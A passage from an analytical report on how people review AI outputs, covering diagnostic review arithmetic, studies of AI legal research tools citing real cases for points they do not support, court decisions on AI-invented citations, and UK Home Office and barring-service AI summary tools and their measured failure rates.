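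Microsoft's figures put accuracy before review (a) at 83% and the share of caught errors that the reviewer corrects (q) at 36%. Rates from Choudhury and colleagues suggest that she rejects about 16.5% of right diagnoses (f) and catches about 50% of wrong ones (e). In 100 cases, she would reject about 14 of the 83 right diagnoses, catch eight or nine of the 17 wrong ones, and correct three of those. Accuracy would fall from 83% to about 72%. Her review would improve accuracy only if she rejected fewer than about 4% of the right diagnoses.

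These rates come from different people and cases, so the result is only an illustration, but research on real clinicians also suggests that a reviewer who overrules a better diagnostician on instinct makes decisions worse. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which a chatbot outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to it did no better than those without. They also cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change.

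The calculation changes if the reviewer can reject an answer without having to replace it. Suppose the same reviewer, still poor at spotting errors, sends every doubtful case for another test or to a specialist, and that this settles the diagnosis. The 14 right answers she doubted are now kept, after a delay, and the eight or nine errors she caught are corrected. Accuracy rises to more than 91%, with about 22 cases in every 100 needing further work. Real follow-up would not settle every case, and some patients can't wait for it, but a reviewer who can refer the cases she doubts need not be the better diagnostician to be useful.

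A physician may also be better at checking the parts of an answer than at judging the whole. Even if she could never have named a rare disease, she can open the lab report and see that the potassium result belongs to a different date, or read the guideline and see that it excludes pregnant women. Links make these checks quick, for the reason Fok and Weld illustrated with their maze. They help much less with the step from ten accurate findings to one diagnosis, where no single passage settles the matter and the AI may be the better judge.

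Simulated cases leave out much of what such checks would catch. The findings come from a written case, so someone has already examined the patient, decided what to record and, for the journal's cases, established the answer. Real patients forget which pills they take, their charts contain copied errors, and some never get a definite diagnosis. A physician in the room can notice that a man described as "walking unaided" is holding on to the wall, but a link to his chart would not show this. A diagnosis score also does not measure the choice of treatment, which depends partly on the patient's wishes and the risks he will accept.

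Microsoft's comparison doesn't measure how large these advantages are, because it compares the system with physicians but not with physicians who review its answers with the evidence in front of them. If AI keeps improving, there will be less reason to have a generalist approve every diagnosis, but the facts behind each diagnosis will be worth checking as long as charts contain mistakes.

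## Legal research tools and court filings: citations that look right and are wrong

Lawyers, like physicians, use AI tools that cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. But a lawyer's citations go to a judge, and usually to an opponent who gains by finding a mistake. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a court opinion normally describes each side's arguments, and often a lower court's decision, before the court's own ruling. The opinion can therefore contain many statements that the court rejected.

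### The Stanford test of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of the AI research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. It covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve legal documents before writing an answer. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

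The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, so they could not choose questions after seeing which the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exams, and 70 concerned law that varies by jurisdiction or has changed over time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that the tool should correct.

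The researchers graded every answer by hand. Suppose a tool answers that the US Constitution protects the right to same-sex marriage. The answer is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court case that established the right. It is incomplete if it cites nothing, and so is a refusal to answer. It is hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. An answer that denies the right exists is hallucinated whatever it cites. A fourth person, who had only the written criteria, regraded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

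| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column gives hallucinated answers as a share of all accurate and hallucinated answers. It shows that the 17% rate makes Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was, because the tool seldom gave a complete answer and got nearly half of those wrong. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 answering from memory. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools did respond, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

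Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard, so these rates don't represent ordinary legal work. The rates do show that the advertised claim was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. The researchers point out that, by that standard, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations.

### A real case cited for the opposite of its ruling

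In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California case about a restrictive covenant (a condition that limits how an owner can use a property) that barred anyone from running a grocery store in the building. According to the tool, the court found the covenant potentially unfair and unenforceable. The reference is correct and the case is on the right subject, but the trial court had found the covenant unenforceable, and the appeal court, whose opinion the tool cited, reversed that finding.

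A lawyer who opened the link would see the right parties and covenant, and probably a sentence saying a court had refused to enforce it. To find the error, she would have to notice which court the sentence described and then read on to the ruling. If she copied the tool's answer into a brief, she would be citing a case that supports her opponent.

According to another answer, a court had recognized players' rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

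Magesh and colleagues found that some Westlaw answers repeated points from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software withheld citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but left the text in place. If so, the tool removed the links from the claims most likely to be false.

### Newer tests

The Stanford rates are now out of date, since the answers date from March to May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. Vals AI's *VLAIR* evaluated answers from July 2025 to 200 legal research questions. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a separate score for citing relevant and valid sources, the specialist tools averaged six points higher than ChatGPT. All four products scored higher on both measures than a group of lawyers working without AI.

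This test cannot show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. The trade article *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also notes the absence of the market leaders. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, which may make the results of those that stayed look better.

Other recent work suggests that models seldom invent a legal source but often cite the wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used an AI judge to grade 5,140 citations by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model. A legal team checked a sample of the citations and agreed with the AI judge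 91% of the time.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) shows that models can pick the closest case when none fits, which is one way unsupported citations arise. Models read a passage from an American opinion that cites a case, then chose among five descriptions of what the cited case had held. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so that the correct choice was "none of these". Six general-purpose models picked a description for 38% to 86% of these passages. The models were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may make this error less often.

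Fabricated citations have not disappeared. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting requests. They counted citations to cases that do not exist and citations that paired one case's name with another's reference. The rate of these errors fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced.

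### How many decisions deal with AI errors

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the main database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,203 entries when Demir consulted it for an October 2026 paper, and 1,264 of them were decisions from 2026. At the end of 2025 the database had 712 entries, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Demir's count includes 939 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them during 2026. The figure for 2026 will probably also grow as he adds decisions he has not yet recorded.

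Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and discussed it more than in passing. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions he describes as judgment calls. Each entry records who used AI, which tool if known, the type of error and any penalty. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most entries involve people representing themselves.

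The count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without mistakes, or how many mistakes went unnoticed. AI use is also growing, so the number of bad filings could rise even if users were no more careless than before. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

Recorded cases have grown similarly in Britain, on a smaller scale. Lee (2026) had heard of two or three British cases by February 2025 and had listed 100 by October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. People without lawyers account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

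Charlotin also lists specialist tools (a LexisNexis product or CoCounsel, a legal assistant now owned by Thomson Reuters) in three American cases from late April 2026 that involved fabricated case law. The lawyers may not have described their use of these tools accurately, but lawyers who subscribe to a legal database evidently do not always consult it.

In 933 of the 2,203 entries (42%), someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. In the Colombian test, such errors were about 28 times as common as fabricated citations. The comparison is rough because one source counts court cases and the other counts individual citations to a different country's law. Still, it suggests that many unsupported citations pass through court unnoticed.

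### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Both judges explained what happened in letters to the federal courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT to research a securities case, although Neals did not allow it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. Both offices normally put drafts through several reviews, including a check with citation software. In each case, an early draft went onto the court's public record without those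 reviews.

Lawyers for the defendants noticed the errors in both cases. Wingate replaced his order three days after issuing it. The New Jersey order stood for 22 days before defence lawyers wrote to the judge.

Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing and strengthened his reviews. The written ban is the weaker measure, because the intern had already broken a spoken one. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and his staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printouts are a better safeguard, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist and the reviewer has the evidence at hand. But the second clerk must read them to catch real cases that don't support the draft's claims.

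Both judges also removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them. The clerks' offices keep copies, and the Mississippi order is attached to a later motion, but removal makes it harder for outsiders to find out what went wrong.

### What an opponent can catch

The defendants' lawyers knew their cases and had good reason to read the orders closely. An opponent can check in moments whether a cited case exists or contains a quotation, but has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point it is cited for.

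Software has the same difficulty. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether 14 model configurations could catch seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately placed in test material. Verma altered real citations and gave the models the text of the cited case, or of the cited page where the citation named one.

| Seeded error | Caught in court opinions | Caught in lawyers' briefs |
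|---|---|---|
| Citation to an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Citation to another case from the same document | 74–93% | – |
| Right case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Models often accepted a wrong page because it was on the right topic. Some of these misses may be harmless, since a nearby page can occasionally support the same point. However, legal analysts who checked a small sample mostly agreed that the altered citations were wrong.

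False alarms further limit such checkers. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions' citations but also flagged 13% of the valid citations. If a court screened 1,000 citations, 20 of them with the wrong page, the model would catch 12 errors and flag about 128 valid citations, so only about one warning in twelve would point to an actual error. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise about 40 false alarms but catch only seven of the errors.

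Models do better on some other tests. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) had models check 3,396 claims about New York decisions, and the best were right up to 97% of the time. But models were worse at recognizing missing support than direct contradictions.

Checkers can also mistake a gap in a database for a fabricated case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson included in their test material 132 correct citations that a lookup in a free case-law database could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors. A court that relied on such a checker could wrongly accuse people of inventing cases, and those who cannot afford a commercial database would find it hardest to defend themselves.

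An opponent who reads the cited cases can catch wrong descriptions of them, which these programs do poorly. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases. A search for the quoted words would then have found nothing to flag, but the defendants had read the cases, so they wrote to the court again.

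Opponents do not always prevent the damage, even when the citations are fabricated. In a criminal case in May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry for the case lists two fabricated and two misrepresented authorities, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

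When no one contests a case, as with undefended debt claims, the court has to find citation errors itself. A clerk may discover an invented case by looking it up, but a real source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for will usually get through unless someone at the court has time to read it.

### Evidence that the Home Office never saw

A case can also lack an effective opponent because one side never receives the evidence. In October 2026 the UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, warned that AI-generated material could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system". *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports that the tribunal had ten appeals before it that showed signs of abuse. The applicants had typically claimed to be relatives of European citizens with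 the right to live in Britain.

The tribunal had seen realistic bank statements, residence cards, birth and death certificates, and emails that turned out to be false. People often submitted such evidence at the last minute without giving it to the Home Office, the government department opposing the appeals, so the department had no chance to test it. The judges below often did not know this and allowed the appeals.

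These were false documents rather than bad citations, and the tribunal's finding that they were false does not show that AI made them. The tribunal also said that suspected use of AI is not in itself a sign of fraud, and that AI tools can legitimately help people who have no lawyer. An assistant could link accurately to a forged bank statement, and a reviewer who opened the link would still be deceived. Someone would have to check the document itself, perhaps by contacting the bank, and the Home Office could do that only if it knew the document existed.

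### Whether a duty to verify is enough

Lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, anyone who signs a filing vouches that it has a proper basis in law, and the judge can punish violations. Courts and regulators are now making the duty more explicit. Demir reports that California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch for their citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes another court rule with a similar requirement.

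In principle, lawyers should read every case before citing it. Doing so will catch both fabricated and unsupported citations, and it is fairer than leaving that work to their opponents. The federal courts' guidance likewise recommends that staff independently verify everything AI produces (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

Even people who know this duty well often fail to meet it. In a case before England's High Court, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently after an AI answer appeared in an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Penalties have not stopped the problem. An Oregon federal court imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer, according to heise's *AI hallucinations in court*, yet Charlotin's database has more entries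 from 2026 than from all earlier years combined.

None of this shows that most lawyers neglect the duty, because nobody has counted the filings in which they fulfilled it. Greater penalties would not remove all the likely causes of failure. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that some lawyers told courts they had lacked time to check. People without lawyers may not know that AI can invent cases, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Canada has a free national database, so a tribunal there could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search, but American courts can't assume the same.

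A duty also has little force if nobody notices when people break it. California law tells debt buyers what evidence they must file, but the court in Los Angeles still granted many requests that didn't meet the requirement. Courts could instead ask for evidence of the check, as Wingate now does within his own office. Filers could attach the passage that supports each important citation, which would help a reviewer most when no opponent will check the filing. The attachment would have to include the court's own ruling, because a passage from *Doo v. Packwood* that covers only the trial court's decision would seem to confirm the claim that the appeal court rejected.

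## UK asylum casework: one tool without source references and one with them

An asylum claim reaches a tribunal only after a Home Office caseworker has refused it. The caseworker assesses the applicant's interview and the conditions in the country they fled, and the Home Office now has an AI tool for each task. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions from the department's notes on individual countries. Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tools.

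In pilots in 2024, the policy tool gave references to its sources and the summary tool did not. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that the designers left references out of the summaries to reduce technical complexity. Suppose a man said at interview that soldiers detained him in 2019 and 2021, and the summary says 2019 and 2020. Without a page reference that would let her check the dates in seconds, the caseworker has to search the transcript, and she may not think to do that unless something looks wrong. Even if she sees that the man's earlier written statement says 2021, she may conclude that he changed his story and not check the summary.

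### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried each tool in two decision-making units, the offices that interview applicants and decide claims. It chose units that were available and used different ones for each tool.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
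| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Caseworkers logged their own cases, and the evaluation gives no margin of error for either time saving. The 23-minute saving from summaries is the less reliable figure because each phase had only 15 people in the comparison group, so a few slow readers could account for part of it. The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision. That comparison is somewhat more reliable because its two groups handled a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim.

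Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions from each pilot and found that a similar share passed with and without the tools. The evaluation doesn't give the sample sizes, and the baseline was low. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the latest report by the UK's independent borders inspector, shows that only 51% of sampled decisions in the main asylum units were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, a period that includes both pilots. In another 42%, the reviewers found serious faults but thought the outcome was correct.

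A bigger weakness of the summary tool's pilot as a test of safety is that technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers never saw the summaries that the specialists thought were faulty, so the pilot could not measure how many of those errors they would have caught. The screening also makes it unsurprising that reviewers traced none of the faulty decisions to the tool.

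Even after this screening, 23% of users (probably six of the 26 who gave usable survey replies) were not fully confident in the summaries. A second survey, after the autumn phase, drew only six replies, and the Home Office left them out.

### What references might have added

Some caseworkers told interviewers they had saved little time because the summaries gave no source references. Checking a summary without references means going back through the transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to shorten. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which support helped when it made checking much easier than starting again.

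Users of the policy search reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. This figure is encouraging, but it combines information and references in one rating, and it measures user satisfaction rather than how many of the references supported the answers. A caseworker who received a wrong answer with a plausible reference might well have rated it sufficient.

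The two pilots differed in their tasks, people and offices as well as in whether the tool gave references, so they are not a controlled comparison. One task was finding the right paragraph among many country notes, and the other was reading a single transcript. The policy search might have saved more time simply because its task involved more searching.

The difference in confidence between the two tools is also smaller than it looks. Open Rights Group reports that 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries and 5% were not confident in the policy search, but "not fully confident" is a much weaker complaint than "not confident". In the same survey, 79% were confident that the policy search represented the country notes accurately. The other 21% did not say so, which is almost the same share as the 23% for summaries. A slightly larger share of users wanted to keep the summary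 tool, which has no references, than the policy search. With so few replies, that difference could be chance.

A fair test would give some caseworkers summaries with references and others the same summaries without them. The Home Office had the transcripts and staff to run this test in 2024, which would have addressed the users' main complaint.

### Rollout, and whether the summaries now have references

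The policy search reached all asylum caseworkers by July 2025, but many were slow to take it up. In the inspector's survey that month, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used it and 142 had used no AI tool. Of the 138 who rated the accuracy of the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 21 disagreed. Those ratings also cover other tools, which 38 respondents had used. Inspectors found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Tuckett describes the policy search's effectiveness and reliability as "varied" but gives no error rate.

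The summary tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris, then the minister responsible. In an answer two weeks earlier, Norris had said that specialists were still testing the policy search. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that this testing had stopped. If so, the policy search, which provides references, now gets less routine checking than the summary tool, which was launched without them.

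It is unclear whether the live summaries have references. The pilot evaluation said the designers could reconsider whether to include them, and it recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout. A legal opinion published the month before launch still listed the ability to trace a summary back to the transcript as a missing safeguard, but it relied on public information about the pilot. Norris described the live tool's output as a "concise summary document" and did not mention references. In October the Home Office said its tools help staff in "navigating interview records". References would make that easier, but the statement doesn't show that the summaries have them.

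The summaries probably still lack source references, because a department under criticism for leaving them out would have good reason to announce that it had added them. But *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) goes too far in stating that caseworkers cannot trace an error, since its evidence for this comes from the pilot.

### One summary in five failed a check

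Illingworth also quotes the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests about the live tool. Specialists inside the department had checked 203 summaries since the rollout, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 17% to 28%.

The two figures leave 19 summaries unaccounted for, and the published replies do not explain them. Specialists may have flagged them without passing or failing them, since both failed and flagged summaries go to a second review. With the 45 failures, that would make 64 summaries for second review, but the second review covered only 56, so eight may still have been waiting. The failure rate would be 32% if all 19 were failures, and 24% if the Home Office had no result for them.

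Of the 56 summaries in the second review, 30 failed again. Open Rights Group counts these as 15% of the original sample and compares both reviews' failure rates with the 9% of summaries that specialists removed during the pilot. The 15% figure may be the better estimate, because those summaries failed both reviews. Its confidence interval is about 11% to 20%, so it still appears somewhat higher than the pilot's rate.

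However, the specialists applied different tests in the pilot and in live use. In the pilot, they removed summaries for inaccuracy or missing information. In live use, a summary fails if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. Relevance, one of three other criteria on the marking form, covers whether key facts from the interview are missing, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score.

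A specialist could fail a summary with a serious gap by judging it not useful, but the published criteria don't require this. Suppose the summary correctly describes the man's detention in 2019 but leaves out his detention in 2021, when soldiers tortured him. Every sentence matches the transcript, and the caseworker gets a fair idea of what kind of claim it is, so the summary could pass without the fact most likely to decide the case. References would not reveal the omission, because each would lead to a passage about 2019.

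The true share of summaries with a serious fault may therefore be higher than 22%, but it could also be lower if specialists failed some summaries for being too vague to be useful. The specialists have already recorded relevance scores, which would help settle this.

Open Rights Group calculates that the 203 summaries were only about 0.3% of those produced between April and July. This rough estimate assumes some 70,000 cases, which is four months' work at the Home Office's average rate, but the tool was live for only about three of those months. It also assumes that every case had a summary. The correct share could easily be twice as large.

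The 203 summaries checked are enough for a useful estimate of the failure rate if they were chosen at random, because the number checked matters much more than their share of the total. But the small share means that nearly all summaries in live use go straight to the caseworker, whereas in the pilot a specialist reviewed every summary first. Even if only 25,000 cases had a summary, a failure rate of 22% would mean about 5,500 poor ones.

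Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly says that this is poor evidence of the summaries' quality, because busy people rarely fill in voluntary reports. But the low number suggests that the Home Office can't rely on caseworkers to report the tool's errors.

Open Rights Group's claim that the summaries have "no quality assurance" is too strong, since the 203 checks are a form of it. Its finding that the department plans no independent audit is more worrying. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris gave only the pilot figures, and the later figures became public through freedom of information requests.

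### Whether caseworkers read the whole transcript

The Home Office's main answer to these concerns is that a person reads the original evidence. According to Norris, caseworkers are "required to read all evidence and case notes" before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that nobody requires them to check the AI's output against its source. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary, and might still remember the summary's version.

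The requirement is hard to reconcile with the claimed 23-minute saving, because the pilot measured that saving on the task of reviewing transcripts. The evaluation reports it as 32%, which implies that the average review fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

There are other explanations. A reader who already knows the outline of a story reads it faster. Caseworkers also reread transcripts to refresh their memory, and several told the evaluators that they used the summary for this. In the inspector's survey, 73% of caseworkers said that their unit often or always used an "interview-decide" model, a name that suggests the same person interviews the applicant and decides the claim. Skipping some pages of the transcript may do little harm if the caseworker has already heard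 the testimony, but it is riskier if she never met the applicant and is reading the transcript for the first time.

The pilot recorded how long caseworkers took but not what they read, so its results can't show whether they read faster or skipped pages. Ministers can fairly say that caseworkers are required to read everything, but they can't fairly claim that caseworkers do so until the Home Office measures it.

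The department's routine quality checks provide little reassurance. Reviewers check whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim, but they see only what the caseworker wrote, and a caseworker can mention a document in a decision letter after skimming it. Norris cited these checks in a letter to an MP in June, but Illingworth reports that they do not cover the AI summary. The internal target is to check 2% of decisions.

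Working conditions make skimming more likely because they give staff good reason to save time. In the inspector's survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers prioritized the quantity of their output, and only 2% said quality. Managers raised the output targets that same month. People typically left the job after about 11 months, so many of those using the summaries will have little experience of what a good one should contain. The inspector gathered this evidence before the summary tool's full rollout, so the tool did not cause these problems.

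References would be useful to caseworkers whether or not they had read the whole transcript. Those who had could use them to find a passage again when writing the decision, and those who had read only part of it could at least check the few statements on which the claim depends.

The time caseworkers saved has not led to more decisions. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. This is weak evidence against the tools. The number of claims awaiting a decision fell from nearly 98,000 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025, so caseworkers presumably had fewer to decide. The smaller backlog does not explain the longer wait after interviews as easily, but staffing and changes in priorities could both affect it.

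### The legal opinion and the applicant's right to correct mistakes

Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* announced the March 2026 legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion, which Open Rights Group published as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, is more conditional than that headline. Its main arguments concern what happens if the Home Office uses error-prone tools without adequate safeguards.

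The first argument relies on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A state must assess rigorously whether someone would face such treatment if returned. The barristers argue that an assessment is unlikely to be rigorous enough if it uses an AI summary that may contain mistakes or omit material facts and nothing is done to reduce that risk.

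They also invoke the Tameside duty, a rule of English public law that requires a public body to make reasonable enquiries before it acts. In their view, the Home Office must find out how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, whether they treat some groups worse, and whether a simpler method would do. A decision could also be irrational in law if the caseworker relied on a summary at the expense of the transcript. Using the tools may also breach data protection law if applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

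The barristers' opinion was commissioned by a campaign group and is not a court ruling, and some of its factual premises are weaker than others. It assumes that caseworkers cannot trace the policy search's answers to their sources, but the pilot evaluation reports that the tool gave references. The barristers also found no clear instruction that staff must consider all the original material. The following month, the minister, Norris, told Parliament that staff must do so, although a parliamentary answer is not the same as guidance given to caseworkers. He had also said that no standard operating procedure existed for the policy search.

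The argument about enquiries has become stronger since March because the Home Office now has its own evidence that about one in five sampled summaries failed. It would have to show a court how it responded.

The applicant's position has not improved either. He can correct the record of his interview but cannot see the summary of it, although he is the person most likely to notice if it left out one of his two detentions. In an August letter that Illingworth quotes, Turley wrote that asylum seekers are "not specifically told AI has been used". In American courts, by contrast, opposing lawyers found the AI errors in two judges' orders because they knew the cases and could read the orders.

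An applicant can challenge an error that appears in the refusal letter, but a summary can also do harm that the letter doesn't reveal. If the summary leads the caseworker to treat the claim as a case about one detention, she may not mention the second. The applicant will see that the letter ignores it but won't know why, and his lawyer won't know to ask for the summary. A defender of the Home Office could reply that the decision rests on the transcript and that a caseworker's own notes may leave things out too.

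The Home Office's reply to the opinion did not address any of this. According to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, a spokesperson said that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials would make faster, high-quality decisions with its support. The barristers were concerned about the information the AI gives those officials, and had not claimed that it made the decisions.

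Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a later reply stating that staff cannot use the tools in isolation, and that the department monitors their performance and will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that these will cover the tools.

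### Safeguarding referrals: summaries with citations

Another British public body, the Disclosure and Barring Service, has put citations into its AI summaries. It keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, which hold almost 110,000 names. Employers must refer staff they suspect of causing harm, and since 2026 an AI summary has been available to the caseworker who first reads each referral from the online portal. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the tool based on its entry in the government's register of algorithms.

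The tool searches the evidence documents in a referral, pulls out the key information and writes it into a PDF. Each point has a citation to the document it came from. One model writes the text, a second describes any images, and a third handles the search. Besides the citations, the official record lists automatic checks that each statement follows from the retrieved evidence and adds nothing to it.

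These safeguards deal mainly with unsupported statements. They compare the summary with the passages that the search found, so they can't detect a page that the search missed. For example, a referral about a care worker might include a colleague's statement on page 48 that describes an earlier assault. If the search doesn't retrieve that page, the summary can be accurate, pass every check and have a working citation after each point, but still leave out the strongest evidence of danger. How useful the citations are also depends on whether they point to a passage or only to a whole document.

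The service lists these risks in its record, including omissions, unsupported conclusions and overreliance. It addresses overreliance through training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a rule that caseworkers must review the source material. Apart from the quality checks, these measures mostly amount to telling people to be careful. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four each per working day. They have far more time for reading than the court attorneys in Los Angeles, so requiring them to review the source material is at least realistic.

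The service tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figures. Even if testers had found no serious omissions in the 140 cases, the true rate of serious omissions could be as high as 2%, or about 25 referrals a month.

| | Asylum interview summaries | Asylum policy search | Barring referral summaries |
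|---|---|---|---|
| References to sources | None in the pilot; live version unclear | Yes, in the pilot | Yes, to the source document |
| Published results on accuracy | 9% removed in the pilot; 22% of live sample failed | Users' ratings only | None |
| On the government's register of algorithms | No | No | Yes |

The barring service has been more open about its design than the Home Office, which says it is completing its register entries retrospectively. But the Home Office's summary tool is the only one of the three with a published failure rate from live use, which is partly why it looks worse. Nobody outside the barring service can tell whether its citations have led to better summaries or better decisions.

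The two bodies also differ in who can challenge a mistake. A person whom the barring service intends to bar receives a letter with the information it relies on and has eight weeks to respond, so he can dispute a false accusation even if the summary repeated it. This protection doesn't help when a summary misses evidence and the caseworker closes the referral, because the care worker has no reason to complain and the people in his care will not know about the missed evidence.

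## Scores that show no evidence: Houston teachers, child welfare workers and European law

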